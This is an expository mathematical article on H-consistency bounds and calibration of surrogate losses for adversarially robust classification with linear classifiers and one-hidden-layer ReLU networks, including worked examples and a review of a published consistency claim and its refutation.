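# H-consistency bounds for adversarial losses with linear classifiers and one-hidden-layer networks

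## The adversarial loss, its surrogates and the two classes of classifier

An H-consistency bound is an inequality from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules learned from examples perform on new ones. It applies when an algorithm minimises one quantity during training but its users care about another. H is the hypothesis class, the set of functions from which the algorithm picks its classifier. *H-Consistency Estimation Error of Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) presented such bounds for binary classification, and Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), extended them.

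H-consistency bounds are much needed in adversarially robust classification, where a model must still classify an input correctly after someone alters it slightly. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) give the example of a neural network that misreads a traffic sign because of a small advertising sticker on it, which could be disastrous for a self-driving car.

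### The attack and the adversarial zero-one loss

An input $x$ is a vector of $d$ real numbers, its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the pairs $(x,y)$ come from a distribution that the learner does not know. A hypothesis $h$ assigns each input a real-valued score $h(x)$, whose sign is the predicted label. The margin $y\,h(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the score moves away from zero on the correct side.

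An attacker may now replace $x$ by any point $x'$ with $\|x-x'\|_p \le \gamma$. The radius $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $p$-norm fixes what counts as a small change: for $p=2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length, while for $p=\infty$ the attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\gamma$ at once. The adversarial zero-one loss is

$$\ell_\gamma(h,x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\,h(x')\le 0 \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x-x'\|_p\le\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

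and its expectation over the distribution, $R_\gamma(h)$, is the robust error of $h$. A shorter form of the same loss uses the robust margin, the smallest margin the attacker can bring about:

$$m_h(x,y)=\min_{\|x-x'\|_p\le\gamma} y\,h(x').$$

The minimum exists for every continuous $h$ because the ball of radius $\gamma$ is closed and bounded, so the loss is 1 exactly when $m_h(x,y)\le 0$.

The scores that a continuous $h$ assigns to points in the ball around $x$ form an interval. The robust margin is the lower end of that interval if the label is $+1$, and the negative of the upper end if the label is $-1$. When the interval contains zero, $h$ is wrong at $x$ for both labels. This can't happen in ordinary classification, where any prediction is right for one of the two labels. The function $h=0$ is therefore the worst possible choice, with a robust error of 1 on every distribution.

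### Why learners minimise something else

With one-dimensional inputs, $h(x)=x+b$, the single example $x=0.5$ with label $+1$, and $\gamma=0.1$, the robust margin is $0.4+b$. The loss is 1 for $b \le -0.4$ and 0 for $b > -0.4$, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. The gradient therefore gives no information about which way to move $b$. Better search methods don't solve the problem in general either, because minimising the adversarial loss is NP-hard for most hypothesis classes, as Awasthi and colleagues point out. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

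Learners therefore replace the jump by a function $\Phi$ of the margin that is easier to minimise, and keep the attacker. The result is the supremum-based surrogate

$$\tilde\Phi(h,x,y)=\sup_{\|x-x'\|_p\le\gamma}\Phi\big(y\,h(x')\big),$$

the largest value of the loss that the attacker can cause. Its expectation is the surrogate risk $R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$. Four choices of $\Phi$ matter here:

$$\Phi_{\text{hinge}}(t)=\max\{0,1-t\},\qquad \Phi_{\log}(t)=\log_2(1+e^{-t}),$$

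$$\Phi_{\text{sig}}(t)=1-\tanh(kt)\ \ (k>0),\qquad \Phi_\rho(t)=\min\{1,\max\{0,1-t/\rho\}\}\ \ (\rho>0).$$

The hinge and logistic losses are convex and grow without limit as the margin becomes more negative. The other two are not convex, and they are bounded: the sigmoid loss never exceeds 2 and the $\rho$-margin loss never exceeds 1. The $\rho$-margin loss equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 as the margin increases from 0 to $\rho$, and stays at 0 for larger margins.

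All four are non-increasing, and for such functions the supremum simplifies to

$$\tilde\Phi(h,x,y)=\Phi\big(m_h(x,y)\big).$$

The supremum of $\Phi(y\,h(x'))$ over the ball equals $\Phi(m_h(x,y))$. Every $x'$ in the ball satisfies $y\,h(x')\ge m_h(x,y)$, so $\Phi(y\,h(x'))\le\Phi(m_h(x,y))$, and the supremum is at most $\Phi(m_h(x,y))$. If $h$ is continuous, some point of the ball attains the minimum margin, and the loss there equals $\Phi(m_h(x,y))$. This point maximizes the zero-one loss and all the surrogates, so the robust margin determines every loss in the comparison. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) gives the identity for linear classifiers under the $\infty$-norm attack, and later work uses it for general hypotheses.

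Each of the four functions is at least 1 wherever its argument is zero or negative, so $\ell_\gamma\le\tilde\Phi$ at every example and $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$ for every $h$. If the surrogate risk is close to zero, the robust error is therefore close to zero too. But when the data are noisy or the class is too small for the problem, every classifier in the class may have a surrogate risk well above zero, and then the inequality is of little help.

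### Linear functions and one-hidden-layer networks

The explicit bounds concern two classes. The inputs lie in the unit ball, $\|x\|_p\le 1$, though the attacker may step outside it, since the functions in both classes accept any vector. Let $q$ be the conjugate exponent of $p$, so that $1/p+1/q=1$ (with $q=1$ for $p=\infty$, and the reverse). The linear class is

$$\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}=\{x\mapsto w\cdot x+b \ :\ \|w\|_q\le W,\ |b|\le B\},$$

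and the class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with $n$ units is

$$\mathcal H_{\text{NN}}=\Big\{x\mapsto\sum_{j=1}^n u_j\,(w_j\cdot x+b)_+\ :\ \|u\|_1\le\Lambda,\ \|w_j\|_q\le W,\ |b|\le B\Big\}.$$

Here $(z)_+=\max\{z,0\}$ is the ReLU function, $\|u\|_1=\sum_j|u_j|$, and all units share the bias $b$. The positive constants $W$, $B$ and $\Lambda$ limit the score at $x$ to $W\|x\|_p+B$ for a linear function in the class and to $\Lambda(W\|x\|_p+B)$ for a network.

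These caps affect the surrogate risk but not the lowest robust error in the class. Multiplying $h$ by a small positive constant keeps the sign of the robust margin, so the robust error does not change. Any linear function can therefore be scaled down to fit inside $\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$ with the same robust error, so the lowest robust error in the linear class is the same for all positive values of $W$ and $B$. The same argument works for networks with a fixed number of units. The surrogate risk, however, depends on the scale of $h$. When $W$ and $B$ are small, there may be no function in the class that reaches a margin of 1, and the hinge loss then stays above zero even on examples that the classifier gets robustly right.

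The bias lets the linear class give any input a robust margin of up to $B$ for either label, because a linear function with $w=0$ is the constant $b$, which the attacker cannot change. Networks can do the same with constant scores up to $\Lambda B$. Without a bias, this fails near the origin. When Awasthi and colleagues analysed networks without one in 2021, they admitted only inputs whose norm exceeds $\gamma$. The attacker can move any input with a smaller norm to the origin, where such a network always scores zero, so every function in the class is wrong for both labels.

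### The robust margin of a linear function

For linear functions the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Write $x'=x+s$ with $\|s\|_p\le\gamma$. Then

$$y(w\cdot x'+b)=y(w\cdot x+b)+y\,w\cdot s\ \ge\ y(w\cdot x+b)-\|w\|_q\|s\|_p\ \ge\ y(w\cdot x+b)-\gamma\|w\|_q,$$

where the first inequality is Hölder's, $|w\cdot s|\le\|w\|_q\|s\|_p$. The attacker can reach this lower bound. For $1<p<\infty$ and $w\neq 0$ the choice

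$$s_i=-y\,\gamma\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}}$$

has $p$-norm exactly $\gamma$, because $(q-1)p=q$, and gives $y\,w\cdot s=-\gamma\|w\|_q$. For $p=\infty$ the attacker moves every coordinate by $\gamma$ against the sign of $y\,w_i$, and for $p=1$ spends the whole budget on a coordinate where $|w_i|$ is largest. So

$$m_h(x,y)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\gamma\|w\|_q.$$

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives the formula for a general norm, without the bias. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) contains the same step from Hölder's inequality to the worst perturbation. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary in the $p$-norm is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_q$. A linear classifier is robustly correct at $x$ when $x$ is on the correct side of the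 boundary and more than $\gamma$ away from it.

As an example (own calculation), let $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0.1$, $x=(0.3,0.2)$ and $y=+1$. The score is $0.6-0.2+0.1=0.5$. Under an $\infty$-norm attack the relevant norm of $w$ is $\|w\|_1=3$, so a radius of 0.1 lowers the score by at most 0.3 and leaves a robust margin of 0.2. The worst input at this radius is $x'=(0.2,0.3)$, whose score is $0.4-0.3+0.1=0.2$. A radius of 0.2 lowers the score by at most 0.6, and the robust margin becomes $-0.1$. The table gives the losses, with $k=1$ for the sigmoid loss and $\rho=0.5$ for the $\rho$-margin loss.

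| Radius $\gamma$ | Robust margin | Adversarial zero-one | Hinge | Logistic | Sigmoid | $\rho$-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.538 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.074 | 1.100 | 1 |

The zero-one loss jumps at $\gamma=0.5/3\approx 0.167$, the $\infty$-norm distance from $x$ to the boundary. Beyond that radius the $\rho$-margin loss stays at 1, while the hinge loss keeps rising by 3 per unit of radius. An $\infty$-norm attack of radius 0.2 can therefore cause a misclassification, but the worst 2-norm attack of that radius lowers the margin by only $0.2\times\sqrt5\approx 0.447$, so $x$ is still classified correctly with a margin of about 0.053.

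### Why a network has no such formula

The linear calculation works because the same direction of attack is worst at every input. In a network, each hidden unit has its own worst direction, and units switch on and off as the input moves. Zhong therefore writes the network's lowest score over the ball as a minimum over $x'$ and does not solve it.

A network with two units on one-dimensional inputs already shows the difficulty (own calculation):

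$$h(x)=\tfrac12(x+0.1)_+ +\tfrac12(-x+0.1)_+ .$$

Take $x=0.2$, $y=+1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, so the attacker can reach any point from 0 to 0.4. The score at $x$ is 0.15. Near $x$ only the first unit is active and the slope is $\tfrac12$, so the linear formula gives a robust margin of $0.15-0.2\times\tfrac12=0.05$. Minimising each unit separately also gives 0.05, because the first unit has a minimum of 0.05 at $x'=0$ and the second has a minimum of 0 at any $x'$ from 0.1 upwards. No single $x'$ attains both minima. Between 0 and 0.1 the changes in the two units cancel and the score stays at 0.1, and beyond 0.1 it rises, so the true robust margin is 0.1.

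In one dimension, one can check the few points where a unit switches. In many dimensions, the switching surfaces cut the ball into linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of units. If every $y\,u_j$ is positive, the attacker minimises a convex function, which a numerical solver can do reliably. With mixed signs, the problem is no longer convex. For a general model, even checking robustness at one input is NP-hard, a result that Awasthi and colleagues cite from earlier work. Trying attacks on a network gives only a lower bound on its adversarial loss, since the search may miss a stronger attack.

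### Estimation error and excess error

Write $R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)$ for the lowest risk under a loss $\ell$ that members of $\mathcal H$ can attain or approach, and $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$ for the set of all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means every function. The excess error of $h$ measures it against $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$, and it splits in two:

$$R_\ell(h)-R^*_\ell(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})=\big(R_\ell(h)-R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)\big)+\big(R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)-R^*_\ell(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\big).$$

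The first bracket is the estimation error, which measures how far $h$ falls short of the best in its class. The second is the approximation error, which measures how far the best in that class falls short of the best of any function. Suppose the best robust error of any function is 0.05, the best in $\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$ is 0.12, and a trained linear classifier has 0.15. Its excess error is 0.10. More data or better optimisation within the class could remove at most 0.03, the estimation error. The other 0.07 is approximation error, which would remain unless the learner changed the class.

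A learner who minimises a surrogate over $\mathcal H$ controls the surrogate estimation error, $R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H)$. The goal is a small robust estimation error, $R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H)$, but the inequality $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$ does not bound it in terms of the surrogate estimation error. If the lowest hinge risk in the class is 0.90 and $h$ has hinge risk 0.91, the surrogate estimation error is 0.01, but the inequality implies only that the robust error of $h$ is at most 0.91. Another classifier in $\mathcal H$, with small scores and therefore a high hinge risk, might have a robust error of 0.10.

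The question is whether, and for which surrogates, a small surrogate estimation error guarantees a small robust estimation error, and how small. Consistency gives this guarantee only in the limit, as the surrogate estimation error tends to zero. An H-consistency bound must hold for every $h$ in the class, at a finite distance from the optimum. It also involves the minimizability gap, which depends on the class and the distribution and which training cannot reduce.

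## Calibration and consistency within a class of classifiers

A surrogate loss $\ell_1$ is $\mathcal H$-consistent for a target loss $\ell_2$ if, for every distribution and every sequence $h_1,h_2,\dots$ in $\mathcal H$,

$$R_{\ell_1}(h_n)-R^*_{\ell_1}(\mathcal H)\to 0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_{\ell_2}(h_n)-R^*_{\ell_2}(\mathcal H)\to 0.$$

The target here is the adversarial zero-one loss $\ell_\gamma$. Both sides of the definition compare $h_n$ with the best classifier in the same class. The definition must hold for every distribution, so a single distribution where it fails shows that a loss is not consistent for the class.

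It is easier to study one input at a time. Fix $x$ and let $\eta$ be the probability that its label is $+1$. The conditional risk of $h$ at $x$ and its lowest value in the class are

$$C_\ell(h,x,\eta)=\eta\,\ell(h,x,+1)+(1-\eta)\,\ell(h,x,-1),\qquad C^*_\ell(x,\eta)=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}C_\ell(h,x,\eta),$$

and the conditional regret of $h$ is the difference between them. The surrogate is $\mathcal H$-calibrated if for every $x$, every $\eta\in[0,1]$ and every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that, for all $h\in\mathcal H$,

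$$C_{\ell_1}(h,x,\eta)<C^*_{\ell_1}(x,\eta)+\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C_{\ell_2}(h,x,\eta)<C^*_{\ell_2}(x,\eta)+\varepsilon.$$

Equivalently, the functions whose target regret at $x$ is at least $\varepsilon$ all have a surrogate regret above some positive number.

The conditional risk of the adversarial loss is $1-\eta$ if $h$ is positive on the whole ball around $x$, $\eta$ if $h$ is negative on the whole ball, and 1 if $h$ is zero somewhere in the ball or changes sign on it.

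Consistency implies calibration. If calibration fails at some $x$ and $\eta$, there are functions $h_n$ whose surrogate regret at that $x$ and $\eta$ tends to zero while their target regret stays above some $\varepsilon > 0$. Consistency then fails for the distribution that always produces this $x$ and gives it label $+1$ with probability $\eta$.

### From one input to a whole distribution

The converse holds when the class satisfies, for both losses,

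$$R^*_\ell(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_x\big[C^*_\ell(x,\eta(x))\big].\tag{1}$$

The left side is never smaller than the right because it requires one member of $\mathcal H$ for all inputs, while the right side allows a different member at each input.

Suppose that (1) holds and that $\ell_1$ is calibrated. The surrogate estimation error of $h_n$ is then the average of its conditional surrogate regrets. These are nonnegative, so if the average tends to zero, the probability that the regret exceeds any fixed $\tau > 0$ also tends to zero. Fix $\varepsilon > 0$. Calibration gives each $x$ a positive threshold such that the target regret is below $\varepsilon$ whenever the surrogate regret is below the threshold. Since every threshold is positive, the probability that the threshold is below $\tau$ tends to zero as $\tau$ does. The target regret of $h_n$ is therefore below $\varepsilon$ except on a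 set whose probability tends to zero as $n$ grows. Since the target loss is at most 1 and $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, the average target regret tends to zero. By (1), this average is the target estimation error.

For the ordinary zero-one loss over all measurable functions, (1) is automatic. The loss at $x$ depends on $h$ only through the number $h(x)$, and some member of $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$ takes the best value at every $x$ at once. For the logistic loss that value is $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, for instance 1.39 where $\eta=0.8$, and $x\mapsto\ln\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$ is itself a measurable function. (Where $\eta$ is 0 or 1 the best score is infinite, and a large finite score comes as close as needed.)

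The adversarial loss at $x$ depends on the scores throughout a ball around $x$, and the balls around nearby inputs can overlap. Take two inputs on a line, 0 with label $+1$ and 0.1 with label $-1$, each with probability $\tfrac12$, and let $\gamma=0.1$ (own calculation). The conditional robust risk can be made 0 at each input separately, so the right side of (1) is 0. But a function that classifies both inputs robustly would have to be positive on $[-0.1,0.1]$ and negative on $[0,0.2]$, which is impossible because these intervals overlap. The best robust error is therefore $\tfrac12$, even over all measurable functions.

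A small class can violate (1) even without an attacker, because one weight vector determines the scores at all inputs. In Steinwart's 2007 theory of surrogate losses, on which Awasthi and colleagues build, calibration implies consistency for any distribution that meets a condition called minimizability. This condition requires that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, a single member of $\mathcal H$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest conditional risk at every input.

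### Which margin losses are calibrated for linear functions

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), began the study of calibration under attack with the class

$$\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}=\{x\mapsto w\cdot x:\ \|w\|_2=1\},$$

for inputs in the unit ball of at least two dimensions and a 2-norm attack. It is smaller than the $\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$ of the explicit bounds, with no bias and a fixed norm. Because $\|w\|_2=1$, the attacker lowers every margin by exactly $\gamma$, so

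$$\ell_\gamma(h,x,y)=1\iff y\,(w\cdot x)\le\gamma .$$

Here the adversarial loss is a function of the ordinary margin, so at a given $x$ only the score $s=w\cdot x$ matters. This score can take any value between $-\|x\|_2$ and $\|x\|_2$. If $\|x\|_2\le\gamma$, every classifier in the class is wrong under the adversarial loss for both labels, and calibration holds trivially. Calibration therefore needs to be checked only when $\|x\|_2>\gamma$.

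Consider plain margin losses $\Phi(y\,h(x))$, without a supremum. If $\Phi$ is convex, calibration fails at $\eta=\tfrac12$, because

$$\tfrac12\Phi(s)+\tfrac12\Phi(-s)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\tfrac12 s-\tfrac12 s\big)=\Phi(0),$$

with equality at $s=0$. A weight vector perpendicular to $x$ thus reaches the lowest surrogate risk at $x$. Its conditional robust risk is 1, while a score above $\gamma$ would give $\tfrac12$. For the logistic loss the conditional surrogate risk is 1 at $s=0$ and about 1.17 at $s=1$, so minimisation actively moves the score into the region where the attacker always wins. In ordinary classification this does no harm, since every nonzero score has an error of $\tfrac12$ at such an input, and scores near zero are as good as any. The supremum-based versions of convex losses fail as well.

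A calibrated loss must therefore make $\Phi(s)+\Phi(-s)$ smaller for large scores than for small ones. Bao and colleagues considered losses for which this sum is quasi-concave, meaning that on any interval it is nowhere lower than at the lower of the two endpoints. They called such losses quasi-concave even, and their published condition for calibration was

$$\Phi(\gamma)+\Phi(-\gamma)>\Phi(1)+\Phi(-1).$$

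The condition is too weak, because the paper used the wrong definition of calibration. It compared the conditional risk at $x$ with the lowest value reachable at any input in the unit ball, where scores go up to 1. At an input of norm 0.3 no member of the class can score more than 0.3. The corrected theorem of Awasthi and colleagues concerns bounded, continuous, non-increasing $\Phi$ with $\Phi(-t)>\Phi(t)$ for $\gamma<t\le1$, and with a conditional risk that is quasi-concave in $s$ for every $\eta$. Such a loss is calibrated for $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ if and only if

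$$\Phi(\gamma)+\Phi(-\gamma)>\Phi(t)+\Phi(-t)\quad\text{for every } t\in(\gamma,1].\tag{2}$$

The proof is short in this setting. Let $r=\|x\|_2>\gamma$ and write $C(s)=\eta\Phi(s)+(1-\eta)\Phi(-s)$. By symmetry it is enough to take $\eta\ge\tfrac12$. If $\eta>\tfrac12$, the scores with positive robust regret are those in $[-r,\gamma]$, and by quasi-concavity $C$ is lowest there at $-r$ or at $\gamma$. Both values exceed $C(r)$:

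$$C(-r)-C(r)=(2\eta-1)\big(\Phi(-r)-\Phi(r)\big)>0,$$

$$C(\gamma)-C(r)=\eta\big(\Phi(\gamma)-\Phi(r)\big)-(1-\eta)\big(\Phi(-r)-\Phi(-\gamma)\big)>0.$$

The last inequality holds because $\eta\ge1-\eta$ and (2) makes the first bracket larger than the second, which is nonnegative. If $\eta=\tfrac12$, the bad scores are those in $[-\gamma,\gamma]$, and the second comparison covers them. Conversely, suppose (2) fails at some $t$, and take $\eta=\tfrac12$ and an input of norm $t$. The score $\gamma$ then has the lowest surrogate risk available at that input, although the attacker wins against it for both labels.

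The ramp loss $\min\{1,\max\{0,(1.5-t)/2\}\}$ shows the difference between the two conditions at $\gamma=0.1$ (own calculation). The sum $\Phi(t)+\Phi(-t)$ equals 1.5 for all $|t|\le0.5$ and falls to 1.25 at $t=1$, so the published condition holds. However, at an input of norm 0.3 with $\eta=\tfrac12$, every available score, including 0, has a surrogate risk of 0.75.

For the sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(kt)$ the sum is 2 at every $t$, so (2) fails. Shifting the loss to the right, for example to $1-\tanh(k(t-\gamma))$, makes (2) hold, and for $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ the supremum over the attack produces exactly this shift. For the $\rho$-margin loss the sum is $1+\max\{0,1-|t|/\rho\}$, which strictly decreases in $|t|$ until $|t|=\rho$. The plain $\rho$-margin loss is therefore calibrated for $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ if and only if $\rho>\gamma$. With the supremum it is calibrated for every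 $\rho>0$ and every symmetric class (one that contains $-h$ whenever it contains $h$), including neural networks.

### The consistency claim and its refutation

The abstract of the 2020 paper defines a surrogate loss as calibrated if minimizing it implies minimizing the adversarial loss. This property over a whole distribution is called consistency, and the paper claimed that its calibrated losses had it. In 2021 Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous margin loss, and no supremum-based surrogate built from a continuous non-increasing $\Phi$, is consistent for $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ over all distributions.

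In a corrigendum to their paper, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) withdrew the statement that calibration implies consistency. They also corrected their definition of calibration, required the inequality to hold for every score between $\gamma$ and 1, and strengthened the assumption on the shape of the loss. According to their opening note, all the main results still hold with occasional minor changes. Awasthi and colleagues, whose comments and questions had prompted the corrigendum, thought it did not fully address some of their other objections.

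In the counterexample, $x$ is uniformly distributed on the unit circle. Its angle is $\theta$, and the construction depends on an angle $\sigma$ between 0 and $\pi$. The label is $+1$ for $\theta$ in $(0,\sigma)$ and in $(\pi+\sigma,2\pi)$, and $-1$ for $\theta$ in $(\pi,\pi+\sigma)$. For $\theta$ in $(\sigma,\pi)$, the label is $-1$ with probability $\tfrac34$ and $+1$ with probability $\tfrac14$. The distribution is lopsided because only this arc is noisy. The perturbation radius is $\gamma=\cos(\sigma/2)$, and each classifier is given by a direction $w=(\cos t,\sin t)$.

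Awasthi and colleagues integrate over a dozen cases to find the best classifier. A change of variable shortens the work (own derivation). Since $y(w\cdot x)=w\cdot(yx)$, only the signed point $z=yx$ matters. Relative to a uniform distribution, the density of $z$ on the circle is

| Arc of $z$ | $(0,\sigma)$ | $(\sigma,\pi)$ | $(\pi,\pi+\sigma)$ | $(\pi+\sigma,2\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 7/4 |

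The classifier is robustly correct on $z$ exactly when $w\cdot z>\cos(\sigma/2)$, that is, when $z$ lies within an angle $\sigma/2$ of $w$. Each direction $t$ is therefore robustly correct on the arc of length $\sigma$ centred on $t$. The densest such arc is $(0,\sigma)$, so the unique best direction is $t=\sigma/2$, with robust error $1-\sigma/\pi$.

Now compute how the surrogate risk changes as $w$ turns away from that direction. The derivative depends only on the four places where the density jumps. The jumps are $+\tfrac14$ at 0, $-\tfrac74$ at $\sigma$, $-\tfrac14$ at $\pi$ and $+\tfrac74$ at $\pi+\sigma$. Seen from $t=\sigma/2$, the margins there are $\gamma,\gamma,-\gamma,-\gamma$. Hence

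$$2\pi\,\frac{d}{dt}R_\Phi\Big|_{t=\sigma/2}=\big(\tfrac14-\tfrac74\big)\Phi(\gamma)+\big(\tfrac74-\tfrac14\big)\Phi(-\gamma)=\tfrac32\big(\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big).$$

If $\Phi(-\gamma)>\Phi(\gamma)$, the surrogate risk falls when $w$ turns towards smaller angles, where the density just outside the arc is $\tfrac74$ rather than $\tfrac14$. The classifier then loses some robustly correct points, but the turn also raises the margins of many points that the attacker defeats either way. Those larger margins reduce any such surrogate loss but not the adversarial loss.

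A consistent $\Phi$ would have to satisfy $\Phi(-\gamma)=\Phi(\gamma)$. Awasthi and colleagues let $\sigma$ run from 0 to $\pi$ and conclude that $\Phi$ would have to be even on $[-1,1]$. They then take a distribution with $y=+1$ on the upper half of the circle and $y=-1$ on the lower half. Under this distribution, an even $\Phi$ gives every direction $w$ the same surrogate risk, although their robust errors differ, so an even $\Phi$ is not consistent. The supremum-based case follows because on $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ the surrogate $\tilde\Phi$ is the margin loss $\Phi(t-\gamma)$, which is also continuous.

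The radius in this argument varies with $\sigma$, so the argument rules out a loss that works at every radius. At one fixed $\gamma$, the first step gives only the equation $\Phi(-\gamma)=\Phi(\gamma)$. A different construction, in which every label is $+1$, settles the case of fixed $\gamma$ (own derivation).

- Suppose that $\Phi(\gamma)$ is the lowest value of $\Phi$ on $[-1,1]$. Take a single input of norm 1. A weight vector with $w\cdot x=\gamma$ minimises the surrogate and has a robust error of 1, while $w=x$ has a robust error of 0.
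- Otherwise $\Phi(s_0)<\Phi(\gamma)$ for some $s_0$ in $[-1,1]$. Take $x_1=(\gamma+\kappa,\,c)$ with probability $1-p$ and $x_2=(\gamma+\kappa,\,-c)$ with probability $p$, where $\kappa$ is small and $c$ makes both norms 1. The vector $w=(1,0)$ is robustly right on both. For any $w$ that is robustly right on both, the two scores exceed $\gamma$ and add up to at most $2(\gamma+\kappa)$, so neither exceeds $\gamma+2\kappa$. By continuity the surrogate risk of such a $w$ is close to $\Phi(\gamma)$. A vector with $w\cdot x_1=s_0$ has a risk close to $\Phi(s_0)$ when $p$ is small, which is lower. Every minimiser of the surrogate therefore has a robust error of at least $p$, and the best robust error is 0.

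The construction has no label noise, and some linear classifier resists every attack. Minimisation does not find this classifier because its margins are small.

### Two simulations

Awasthi and colleagues tested these conclusions numerically in the plane, with 10 million samples per risk and a search over a grid of directions $t$. They used hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses, each shifted to the right.

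The Unit Circle experiment is the construction above with $\sigma=\pi/2$, so $\gamma=\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$. The best robust error is 0.500, at $t=\pi/4\approx0.785$.

The Segments experiment has no noise. With $\gamma=0.1$, positive inputs are uniform on the vertical segment from $(0.109,0)$ up to the unit circle, and negative inputs are uniform on its mirror image through the origin. The direction $w=(1,0)$ has a margin of 0.109 on every input, so its robust error is 0. The experiment adds two losses, the convex loss $\max\{0,\gamma/2-t\}$ and the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=0.109$, just above $\gamma$.

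| Loss | Calibrated | Unit Circle: direction $t$ | Unit Circle: robust error | Segments: direction $t$ | Segments: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | | 0.785 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted hinge | no | 0.142 | 0.526 | 1.355 | 0.078 |
| Shifted logistic | no | 0.141 | 0.526 | 1.334 | 0.076 |
| Shifted ramp | yes | 0.129 | 0.526 | 1.355 | 0.078 |
| Shifted sigmoid | yes | 0.132 | 0.526 | 1.350 | 0.078 |
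| $\max\{0,\gamma/2-t\}$ | no | | | 0.524 | 0.011 |
| $\rho$-margin, $\rho=0.109$ | yes | | | 0 | 0 |

On the Unit Circle, all four losses lead to nearly the same classifier, about 37 degrees from the best one. The robust error is only 0.026 higher than the best classifier's because it changes slowly in this range: for $|t|\le\pi/4$ it equals $\tfrac{17}{32}-\tfrac{t}{8\pi}$ (own calculation). The shifted hinge loss is 1.2 minus the margin for every margin up to 1, so minimising it means maximising the average margin. Its minimiser therefore points in the direction of the average signed point, which gives $\tan t=\tfrac17$, or $t=0.142$. The radius $\gamma$ does not enter the calculation. In Segments, the same rule gives $t=1.355$, almost perpendicular to the classifier with zero robust error.

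The ramp row is less certain because the published direction for the Unit Circle does not match the loss given in the appendix. The appendix defines the ramp as $\min\{1,\max\{0,(1-t+\beta)/2\}\}$ with a shift $\beta$ of about 0.9, which satisfies (2), but the published direction fits $\beta=0.2$, for which (2) fails at both radii. With the larger shift, the minimiser would be near $t=0.08$, with a robust error of 0.528 (own calculation). In Segments, the shift does not affect the minimiser. The conclusion therefore still holds, and the sigmoid row supports it without this uncertainty.

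Bao and colleagues had reported simulations that seemed to show consistency. They computed the best risks by assuming equation (1), that the function with the lowest risk in the class also has the lowest conditional risk at every input. Awasthi and colleagues trace the disagreement to this assumption.

In the last two rows of the table, the convex loss $\max\{0,\gamma/2-t\}$ reaches its minimum of 0 within the class for many directions, because it is zero whenever every margin is at least 0.05. Some of those directions leave margins below 0.1, which an attacker can exploit. The $\rho$-margin loss is zero only if every margin is at least 0.109, which holds only for $w=(1,0)$. In a further run, Awasthi and colleagues minimised the $\rho$-margin loss and the ramp loss on growing samples. The robust error fell towards zero, the best possible value, for the $\rho$-margin loss but not for the ramp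 loss, although both count as calibrated.

### When calibration is enough

The two losses in Segments differ in whether some member of the class reaches the lowest surrogate risk of any function. Awasthi and colleagues prove a theorem based on this condition. Let $\Phi$ be an $\mathcal H$-calibrated margin loss, and suppose that, for a given distribution, the best robust error in $\mathcal H$ is zero and some $h^*\in\mathcal H$ satisfies $R_\Phi(h^*)=R^*_\Phi(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})<\infty$. Then small surrogate estimation error in $\mathcal H$ implies small robust error on that distribution.

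The proof consists of checking (1) for both losses. For the adversarial loss the right side of (1) lies between 0 and $R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H)=0$, so the two sides agree. For the surrogate, write $C^*_{\Phi,\mathcal H}$ and $C^*_{\Phi,\text{all}}$ for the lowest conditional risks in the two classes. Then

$$\mathbb E_x[C^*_{\Phi,\mathcal H}]\le R^*_\Phi(\mathcal H)\le R_\Phi(h^*)=R^*_\Phi(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})=\mathbb E_x[C^*_{\Phi,\text{all}}]\le\mathbb E_x[C^*_{\Phi,\mathcal H}].$$

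The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. The argument from calibration to consistency then applies unchanged.

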